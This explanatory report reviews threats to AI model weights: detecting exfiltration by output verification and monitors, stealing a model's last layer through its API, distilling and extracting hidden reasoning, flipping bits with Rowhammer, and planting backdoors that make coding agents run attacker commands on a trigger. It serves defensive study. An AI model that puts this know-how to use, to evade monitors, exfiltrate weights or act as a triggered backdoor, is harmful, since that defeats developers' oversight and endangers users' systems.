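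Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) built a checking system on this idea in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The trusted server feeds the prompt and the finished response through the model together and checks every token at once, which is much more efficient than regenerating the response one token at a time.

It doesn't need to check every message, either. In one of their examples, a service sends a terabyte of text a day as 500 million two-kilobyte messages. If 1 per cent of them carry stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 at random would catch about 1,000 of those.

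Checking is difficult because honest servers don't always produce the same tokens. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can vary slightly with the order of addition, which graphics processors change depending on their workload. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide between them. This affected only about 2 per cent of tokens in the experiments, but the checker must accept more than one token at those positions. Data can be hidden only where more than one token is acceptable, and a position with two acceptable tokens can carry at most one bit.

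On a model with 30 billion weights, the system limited hidden data to under 0.5 per cent of what the responses could otherwise have carried, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. If a model were one terabyte and outgoing traffic were roughly one terabyte a day, stealing it would take over 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this delay may be enough, because a model stolen over months or years may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

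Their false-alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as below 0.01 (1 per cent) and the body gives it as 0.01 per cent. On a billion tokens, the first rate would mean up to ten million false alarms and the second would mean 100,000.

The 200-fold figure also came from ordinary conversations. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) found that the slowdown fell to between 60 and 118 times when the attacker chose the prompts. This attack is realistic because a thief who controls accounts can choose the prompts sent from them.

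### Catching a patient thief

A checker also has to decide when a series of small differences is suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41 and 87 per cent of honest responses contained at least one mismatched token, depending on the model. An alarm for every mismatch would be useless, so they give more attention to mismatches where the expected token was clearly ahead, which rounding is less likely to explain, and combine the evidence over many responses.

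Their monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each response, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the response contained a mismatch of the chosen kind and 0 if it didn't. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ controls how strongly each response changes the score. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A response with a mismatch then multiplies the score by 5.5, and one without halves it. If a tenth of honest responses contain a mismatch, the average multiplier on honest traffic is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score tends to grow only if mismatches become more common than that.

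Ville's inequality, a theorem, limits the chance that such a score ever reaches 200 on honest traffic to at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. The monitor raises the alarm at 200. The risk of having set q too low adds at most another 0.5 per cent, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. In practice, the monitor averages seven such scores, each counting mismatches above a different margin. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving equipment stay like those used for calibration.

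The tests covered four models. A thief who didn't know the seed triggered the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model, and the monitor never gave a false alarm. A thief who knew the seed could restrict changes to places where honest servers also disagree. The monitor always caught such a thief hiding 0.026 bits per token on one model, but on another it never caught one hiding 0.030 bits per token within 250 responses.

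That second leak is too slow to steal a large model. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions for text, 200,000 accounts together receive around 1.3 billion tokens a day, so at 0.030 bits per token the thief would collect about 5 megabytes a day. Stealing their 1.8-trillion-weight model would take over a century, even if it were compressed by a factor of 16. At the same rate, the thief could steal a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,500 tokens, which is why Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that their method can't protect small secrets.

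Output checking also depends on protecting the checker. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the intruder can't alter the trusted checking server or its logs, can't predict which messages the server will examine, and can't send data by any other route, such as the timing of responses. An intruder skilled enough to take over the main servers may well try to take over this one too, but it can be much more isolated because it never has to answer customers.

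### Marking weights so that a stolen copy can be traced

A forensic watermark is a hidden label in the weights that a developer can read from a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues tested one that records when and where the server received its copy. They added error-correction bits to 128 bits of information, then encoded the result as tiny changes to many weights in one layer. Calculating the watermark took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor.

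Fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens changed fewer than 3 per cent of the watermark's bits, and error correction restored all of them. But repairing the compressed Qwen2-1.5B took about 800 times as many tokens, and the watermark wasn't tested against deliberate attempts to remove it. It is therefore uncertain whether the watermark would survive an actual theft.

A watermark can help a developer find the server that leaked and prove ownership in court, but it doesn't prevent the theft. The developer also needs to obtain the stolen weights to read the watermark, which may never be possible if a government or criminal group keeps its copy private.

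### Encrypting weights while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but the model can't compute with encrypted numbers, so the server normally decrypts them into memory. An intruder who controls the server can then copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor works on the data inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read, and encrypts whatever leaves that area.

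The processor also proves what software it is running, which is called attestation. It measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip. The developer's key server releases the decryption key for the weights only if the signature is genuine and the software is an approved version. If the model runs on graphics processors, both they and the main processor must pass this check.

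RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights, and RAND requires it at SL4, though in mid-2024 it still considered the technology too immature for production. If confidential computing works, it rules out the starting assumption of Brown and colleagues' scenario, that the thief can read unencrypted weights on the server. But it doesn't fix flaws in the approved software, which an intruder could exploit after the software passes its check, and the model's responses still have to leave the protected area.

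In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. It places a device between the processor and memory to record the encrypted data passing between them. Because the same data at the same address always encrypted to the same pattern, the researchers could recover the secret keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The researchers showed that this also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors. Two other attacks that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, broke similar protections on servers with an older type of memory.

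These attacks require someone to handle the hardware, so they are of little use to a hacker in another country. They matter more when a developer rents servers in someone else's building, because the operator's staff can reach the machines. Keeping data from the operator is one of the main reasons to buy such hardware, but the developer still depends on guards, vetted staff and regular server inspections.

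## How much of a model can be copied through its public interface?

A customer can copy some of a model's weights or behavior without access to the file that holds the weights. One approach treats the model's responses as equations and solves them for some of the weights. It has so far recovered one layer of a few commercial language models. The other approach, distillation, uses the responses to train a different model, which learns to behave like the original but has its own weights. Distillation is a common technique, and the US government accuses Chinese companies of using it to copy American models on an industrial scale.

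### Solving for the last layer

The last step of a language model is a single matrix multiplication. The model multiplies its final hidden state g by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

l = Wg

The result l is a list of scores, called logits, one per token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Here h is the model's width, meaning the number of entries in the hidden state, and no longer a layer's output. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and h is usually a few thousand, so W is much taller than it is wide. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this shape lets an attacker extract W.

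Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, h is 2 and W = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 1], [2, −1], [1, 2]]. The attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores.

| Hidden state (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0, 5) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5, 5) |
| (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5, 0) |

The third list of scores is the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also produce a combination of the first two lists, because every possible hidden state is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Lists of five numbers could vary in five independent directions, but these vary in only two, so the attacker learns that h = 2.

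The first two lists also let the attacker recover W up to a change of basis. Side by side as columns, they form the matrix [[1, 3], [2, 1], [3, 4], [0, 5], [5, 5]], which equals W times [[1, 3], [2, 1]]. This copied matrix can produce the same scores as W, but it uses different coordinates for the hidden states. For example, the hidden state (2, −1) becomes (−1, 1), which the copied matrix turns into the same five scores.

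In a real model, rounding errors prevent the lists from being exact combinations of each other. Carlini and colleagues handled this with singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent directions and measures the strength of each. The strength drops sharply after the first h directions. On six open-weight models, their estimate of the width was within 1 of the official figure for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the attack found 757 dimensions because the model effectively uses only that many of its 768.

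### What it cost on commercial models

Commercial interfaces didn't return the full list of scores. In early 2024, OpenAI's interface gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The logarithm for token i is

ln pᵢ = lᵢ − ln Σ exp(lⱼ)

The last term is the same for every token in a response, so subtracting one token's logarithm from another's leaves the difference between their scores. Carlini and colleagues could learn four relative scores with each query by using the bias to push four other tokens into the top five and then correcting for it.

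With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers copied W only for the first two models, then deleted the data. The attack costs little, but W is a small part of a large model. In the open-weight LLaMA 65B, for instance, W has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns, about 0.4 per cent of all the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, though the width could help a competitor estimate the size of the whole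 model.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. One proposed defence was to stop customers from using the bias and the log-probabilities in the same query. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive, but an attacker can still adjust the bias until a different token comes out on top and infer the scores from that. Another option is to add noise to the scores, but this seems to protect W better than it protects the width. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) recovered the correct width of a small artificial model even under the heaviest noise tested, while the error in the copied matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

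### Why the method stops there

The attack works because the scores are a linear function of g. Earlier layers have nonlinearities between their matrices, so their outputs don't combine linearly. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer.

A note by Khilar, an independent researcher, examines what an attacker could learn about the layer beneath. Most current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before multiplying by W, which puts all the hidden states on a sphere. The corresponding scores lie on an ellipsoid, whose shape determines the attacker's coordinates up to a rotation. The attacker then knows every hidden state up to that rotation and can study the surface the hidden states form.

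The dimension of that surface can reveal a narrow input to a nonlinear layer, which the original attack misses. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but it takes a two-dimensional plane to contain it. Khilar passed eight-dimensional data through a nonlinear layer in a model of width 64, and the resulting hidden states lay on a curved surface that spanned 40 dimensions. The original attack reported 40, while measuring small patches of the surface gave 7 or 8, close to the true size of the input.

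Most of its weights could not be recovered. The first matrix of that layer had 2,048 weights, and 1,792 of them were effectively free to vary without changing any output, because the data never exercised the corresponding directions. Queries cannot recover information that doesn't affect the responses. Khilar offers no proof for realistic models, where the data may exercise far more directions. But the missing weights hardly matter to someone who wants the model's abilities, since any weights that produce the same responses are just as useful.

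### Training a student on the outputs

In distillation, a developer collects responses from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to assign higher probabilities to the tokens in those responses. The method has many ordinary uses. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it, according to CNAS, a Washington think tank (2026). The disputed use is adversarial distillation, in which a company copies a competitor's model without permission.

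The student is an imperfect copy of the teacher. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the student's abilities depend partly on how many responses the copier can collect and how much computing power is available for training. The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. For example, a student trained on the teacher's programming work may not learn which requests the teacher refuses.

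Responses are more valuable if they include the teacher's reasoning, or chain of thought, as well as its answer. If the question is 17 × 24, the answer, 408, teaches the student one product, while the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408 show a method that also works for other products. Developers normally use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, which means a model makes many attempts and training rewards the successful ones. This is expensive, and copying finished reasoning avoids some of the cost.

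In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) found that a student model scored 67.8 per cent in mathematics when the teacher's responses included the reasoning, but only 31.4 per cent when they didn't. Leaving out the reasoning didn't affect the student's programming, perhaps because finished code already shows most of the steps. None of the other changes to the responses did much to protect the teacher's mathematical ability from being copied.

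### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI gives customers a summary of its models' reasoning and encrypts the reasoning itself. The customer's software receives the encrypted block and sends it back with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. Because the models must be able to read the block, attackers didn't have to break the encryption, as OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* points out. They moved the block into a different conversation and asked a model there to write out the contents.

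Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes tests from early July 2026 on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Independent researchers gave each model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them. That same month, OpenAI detected over 4,000 users making 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, but it didn't say how many succeeded.

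OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a November 2026 post, reports the company's own test of newer defences, in which automated attackers adapted their methods as they tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. On average, they succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

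If the rates for earlier requests had applied to July's 16,000 requests, the attackers would have obtained about 8,600 pieces of reasoning under the old safeguards and about 32 under the new ones. Real attackers may do better or worse. The test used six attacker models, and an outsider may find a method none of them tried.

Several changes contributed to the improvement. OpenAI trained the model to refuse extraction requests and added classifiers that check its inputs and outputs, including data it passes to other software. OpenAI also tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if someone edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read the newer models' reasoning, which should block the route the independent researchers used.

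### Does hidden reasoning stop skills from spreading?

OpenAI also ran an internal study of how cyberattack skills might pass from a teacher model to a student. It trained two copies of the same student model on the teacher's programming and defensive security work. One copy's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other's contained only what a customer normally sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's tool use.

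After this training, the student that saw the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students with reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO reports that the first student then did better than the other only with the largest amount of computation tested, and did worse with less. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The limit seems fairly modest, because reinforcement learning removed much of the advantage of seeing the exact reasoning, and a serious copier would probably use it anyway.

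A provider can also make the visible responses less useful to copiers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to rewrite the reasoning so that a model trained on it learns less, and to add a watermark that could help identify the copy. US agencies recommend that providers vary their responses to suspected copiers or quietly send them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A provider that suspects the wrong customer would then give worse answers to someone who paid for the better model. These measures would also do little against copiers who buy logs of other people's legitimate conversations, a practice described in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation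 attacks* (2026).

### How much do rivals depend on it?

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies call distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data the company took from other models.

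According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed more than 13 million of them to the Chinese developer MiniMax. OpenAI linked a core part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, and the Chinese government rejects the wider accusations.

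At least one detail in the agencies' account conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used it for later versions, though the agencies don't say so. The error doesn't refute the rest of the advisory, but it is a reason to be cautious about a document that shows little of its evidence.

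Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had become mainstream in Chinese industry. In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. But many of the documents concern smaller models with particular skills, so they are weaker evidence about the most capable ones. The Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes a US official who calls industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

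The published numbers measure how much data the companies took, but not how much it helped them. A few billion tokens is little compared with the 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their fairly small models, so the accused companies probably got most of their training data elsewhere. But the amount of data may be a poor guide to its value, since adding the reasoning more than doubled the student's maths score in Jiang's test. Measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model with and without the copied data. The accused companies, which deny the charge, are best placed to do that.

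## What can someone do who can alter the stored weights?

Unlike copying a model's weights, which leaves the original working as before, changing them can affect everyone who uses the model. An attacker can change them on another person's machine or in a file that other people download. Changing a single bit can make the model useless. A more careful attacker can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

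### Why one bit matters

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit, s, gives the sign, five bits give an exponent e, and ten bits give a fraction f between 0 and 1,023. For most values, the number is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

The weight 0.5 has f = 0 and e = 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. The same flip multiplies nearly any weight between −1 and 1 by 65,536, and most trained weights are in that range. If the input to this weight is 2, the amount it adds to the layer's output rises from 1 to 65,536. This is far larger than the other terms, so the later layers compute with the wrong number.

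Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead changes 0.5 to about 0.5005, which hardly matters. An attacker therefore has to flip the right kind of bit, though not many of them. Each 16-bit weight has one top exponent bit, so about one bit in sixteen is a possible target.

### Flipping bits with Rowhammer

Computer memory stores bits as electric charges in rows of cells. The charges leak, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. Reading one row over and over makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster, and a bit there can flip if enough reads happen before the next refresh. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to.

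Researchers had used Rowhammer against ordinary computer memory for years before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) made it work on a separate graphics card. The team used an Nvidia A6000, a 48-gigabyte workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Graphics memory responds about four times more slowly than ordinary memory, and this card refreshes its rows every 22 milliseconds, so a simple program can't read a row enough times before the next refresh. The team ran many reads in parallel and reached nearly 500,000 row activations between refreshes, about five times as many as a single thread could. They also timed the reads to get past a built-in protection that refreshes the neighbours of busy rows.

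Researchers attacked four banks of memory and flipped eight bits in total. A single flip in a top exponent bit reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 per cent.

The attack works only if the attacker can run a program on the same card as the victim's model and the victim's weights end up in a vulnerable part of the memory. Some cloud systems let customers take turns on one card, but a provider can prevent the attack by giving each customer a whole card. Lin and colleagues also assumed that the card's error correction was off.

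*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the single bits that do the most damage to a language model when flipped. The researchers used versions of Qwen and DeepSeek in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file. Testing billions of bits one by one would take too long, so they estimated how far each flip would shift the model's output probabilities and narrowed the list to 15 bits. They chose five for causing factual errors, five for weakening the model's reasoning and five for producing harmful answers.

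Flipping the five bits chosen to produce harmful answers reduced average accuracy to about 5 per cent, compared with 57 per cent after random flips. In one demonstration, the damaged model answered an ordinary question by writing that humans should be exterminated. Users would quickly notice a model that gets almost everything wrong, so the attack is closer to sabotage than to a hidden backdoor.

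Yan and colleagues also report a complete attack that took 31.7 seconds and reduced accuracy from 73.5 per cent to zero. They call it remote, but it requires running a program on the victim's computer, and an attacker with that much access may have easier ways to change the file. The reported attack rate of 464.3 times per second also looks too low for ordinary Rowhammer. Ordinary memory refreshes every 32 to 64 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 30 reads at that rate, while the memory types that Lin and colleagues list need at least 4,800. The rate may count bursts of reads, but until someone reproduces the attack, *GPUHammer* is the more reliable evidence, even though it tested only image models.

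### Error correction and integrity checks

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair mistakes. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. It can repair one wrong bit in that group, and detect two but not repair them. This scheme would probably have stopped *GPUHammer*, whose flips each occurred in a different row. But error correction reduces speed and capacity on cards like the A6000, and some cloud companies let customers turn it off. An attack called ECCploit has also bypassed error correction.

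Rowhammer changes the weights in memory and leaves the file on disk intact, so checking the file won't detect it. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the running model. It runs a fixed test input of about 200 tokens through the model and compares the final layer's output with values recorded when the model was known to be intact. This detected more than 94 per cent of single bit flips and nearly all cases with several flips, and it slowed the models by about 1 to 7.7 per cent.

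*LM-Fix* can also repair up to 50 damaged weights per layer without reloading the model. This takes 1.9 to 5 per cent more memory than the model alone uses and is over 100 times faster than a full reload. An operator doesn't have to run the check after every answer, because finding usable bit flips is slow. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite experiments on graphics memory that took about 30 hours per bank.

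The method has two likely weaknesses. First, it requires an exact match, so rounding differences could cause false alarms unless the test runs identically each time. Second, the 94 per cent figure comes mainly from tests with random flips. *LM-Fix* also did well against published attacks on language models, some of which need only 5 to 25 flips to remove a model's refusals, but an attacker who knew the test input could look for a damaging flip that barely changes the model's output on that input.

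*LM-Fix* also can't detect a problem that was already in the weights when the operator recorded the reference values, such as a backdoor in a downloaded model.

### Planting a backdoor by editing a few neurons

A backdoored model gives normal answers to normal inputs, so it can pass the usual tests. Researchers measure a backdoor by how often the trigger produces the hidden behaviour (its success rate) and how often the behaviour appears without the trigger (its false-trigger rate). A backdoor is more dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that a program lets it run commands and edit files. Besides producing unwanted text, as it would in a chatbot, the backdoor can then run an attacker's commands with the user's permissions.

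Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes Lazarus, a backdoor attack that requires no training and changes fewer than ten neurons. A neuron here is one entry in a layer's output, together with the weights that compute it and the weights that carry it forward. Large models have many dormant neurons, which are close to zero for almost every input, so an attacker can reuse them without affecting ordinary answers.

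The attacker first gives a dormant neuron new input weights u and a threshold c, so that its activation is

a = ReLU(u · x − c)

The attacker wants the neuron's activation *a* to be zero on ordinary text and large when the trigger is present. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report, about 50 examples were enough to train a simple classifier to tell the two cases apart. The neuron's output weights *v* then add *a* × *v* to the hidden state. Transformer layers add their results to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so this addition can persist to the last layer.

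The five-token model from the previous section shows the effect. Its last layer was W = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 1], [2, −1], [1, 2]], and the hidden state (1, 2) gave the scores (1, 2, 3, 0, 5), so the fifth token was the most likely. Suppose v = (2, −1), the same as the fourth row of W, and the trigger makes a = 10. The hidden state becomes (21, −8) and the scores become (21, −8, 13, 50, 5), so the fourth token is now the most likely. Without the trigger, a is zero and the scores stay the same.

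One altered neuron can force a model to output one token, and several in sequence can make it output a command. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test with ten altered neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with eight billion weights. The model spent three turns repairing a web server as instructed. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. A date can also be the trigger, so a backdoor could stay hidden until the start of 2027.

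Further training on clean data may not remove such a backdoor. The gradient for the neuron's output weights is proportional to its activation a, which is zero when the trigger is absent. ReLU then also blocks the gradient to the input weights. Training without the trigger would therefore leave the altered neuron unchanged, unless the training method also shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Real models often replace ReLU with smoother functions that let a small gradient through.

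The attacker needs permission to change the stored weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) says a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide it, so a company's own models are at risk as well as downloaded ones. Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack, but the skill required may be falling, since Anthropic's Claude Code discovered most of the technique by itself during the research, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

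A backdoor can also sit outside the layers most people would think to inspect. Some newer models include Engram, a large table of learned values that the model looks up using short sequences of tokens. A gate controls how much each value affects the hidden state. In *BadEngram*, Fogel (2026) planted a backdoor in this table and left the model's ordinary weights unchanged. In a small controlled model, the backdoor succeeded on 96.6 per cent of inputs with the trigger and appeared on 0.1 per cent of similar inputs without it. Restoring the table's original values or closing the gates cut the success rate to at most 0.32 per cent, which confirms that the backdoor worked through the table.

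The results were weaker on two standard sets of harmful requests, where the trigger made the model comply with 47.8 per cent of one set and 64.0 per cent of the other. When the backdoor was dormant, the model complied with 0.9 per cent of the first set and none of the second. A company that checked only the ordinary weights would find nothing wrong.

### Training a backdoor into a coding agent

An attacker can also publish a fine-tuned version of a popular model and wait for people to download it. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two Qwen3.5 models, of four and nine billion weights, that can run on ordinary hardware. Three of the researchers also contributed to *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), in which Microsoft warned about poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved sets of weights).

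The attacker in *Kerkoporta* controls the fine-tuning but cannot influence the model after publishing it. The trigger reaches the agent through something it reads while working, such as a project file, so the attack works even when the user's request is ordinary. The model then issues a command that deletes the user's files, leaks what they type in the terminal or gives the attacker access to the computer.

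The researchers fine-tuned the models with LoRA on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus poisoned examples that contained the trigger and the command. They paired each poisoned example with a clean version that had neither, so that the models would learn to respond to the trigger rather than the surrounding text. They then tested the models on five public software projects that were not in the training data.

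With one poisoned example for every four clean ones, the backdoor succeeded in 33 to 63 per cent of these tests, depending on the model and the command. With one for every two, it succeeded in 84 to 95 per cent. The false trigger rate was zero in every case but one, where it averaged 5 per cent. These proportions of poisoned data are very high, but an attacker who does the training can easily use them.

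Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary programming, which could discourage people from using them, so the researchers added a short period of reinforcement learning on normal tasks. The table shows average scores on two programming tests, followed by the backdoor's success rate.

| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | Original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
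| | Backdoor added | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| | After 12 further training steps | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9 billion weights | Original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| | Backdoor added | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| | After 22 further training steps | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning restores most or all of the lost ability. That is true of the smaller model, but the larger one hardly recovered on these scores. Excluding runs that exceeded the time limit raises the larger model's scores to 57.8 on the first test, compared with 51.3 for the original, and 57.9 on the second, compared with 59.2. However, a user would still notice an agent that keeps running out of time. The smaller model's gain on the first test also isn't a fair comparison, because the original model didn't get the extra training.

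The backdoor also depended on the models' written reasoning. In the main experiments, the poisoned examples taught the model to mention the trigger in its reasoning before issuing the command. When the researchers removed those remarks from the examples, success on the unfamiliar projects fell to 1 per cent for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Defenders can therefore look for such remarks in a model's reasoning, at least for now. Bigger models may not need them, since the larger model still succeeded 61 per cent of the time on familiar tasks when trained without them.

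People use the same model with different agent programs, which describe their tools in different ways. The researchers prepared the poisoned examples with Claude Code, where the smaller model's backdoor succeeded 97 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in a program called Pi and 37 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. For the larger model, the rates were 91, 77 and 63 per cent.

An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one program on purpose. In another experiment, the models were meant to respond to the trigger only if a particular Claude Code tool was available. When the tool was present, the backdoor succeeded 63 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 95 per cent in the larger one. It never succeeded when the tool was absent. Someone who tested the model in a different program would therefore see nothing unusual, even if they used the right trigger.

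### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. "Undetectable" means that no efficient program can tell a backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. The paper considers a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It gives two constructions, which protect the backdoor against different kinds of inspection.

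The first works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a hidden check so that the model changes its answer only if one part of the input is a valid signature for another part. An outsider who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Even someone who has seen inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make new ones. But an inspector who can read the model's weights and structure may notice the signature check.

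The second construction remains undetectable even if the inspector has the full model and its training data, but it works only for some simple types of model. In one of them, called random Fourier features, the first layer consists of random directions g, and training changes only the layer after it. Each feature of an input x is

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where b is a random offset. An honest trainer draws each g from an ordinary bell-shaped distribution. The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each g so that g · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts the angle by about half a turn, and since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every feature changes sign. If the model decides between two categories by the sign of a weighted sum of these features, its answer flips.

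An inspector trying to detect the backdoor would have to notice that the directions have this pattern along k without knowing k. The proof shows that doing this efficiently would solve a problem closely related to ones that cryptographers believe are hard, even for quantum computers. The attacker can run the rest of the training honestly on the customer's data, because the backdoor comes entirely from the random numbers.

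The theorem rules out a universal backdoor detector if the cryptographic assumptions are correct, but it doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable. The second construction needs a layer that stays random, while training adjusts essentially all of a language model's weights. The proof therefore doesn't cover backdoors like those in *Kerkoporta*, which come from fine-tuning on poisoned examples, or Lazarus, which makes large changes to a few neurons. These may leave traces that a detector can find.

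It may also be possible to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a method that runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combines the answers. This can cancel the effect of k if k is small enough compared with the noise. The method is harder to use with text, because changing even one token can alter the meaning.

### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

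*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft's AI security team that searches language models for backdoor triggers. Backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce text, picks out suspicious phrases and tests how the model reacts to each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output much less random. Approximate versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor too.

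The scanner needs no extra training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. But it needs the model's files, and it works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). Microsoft says the scanner has a low false-positive rate.

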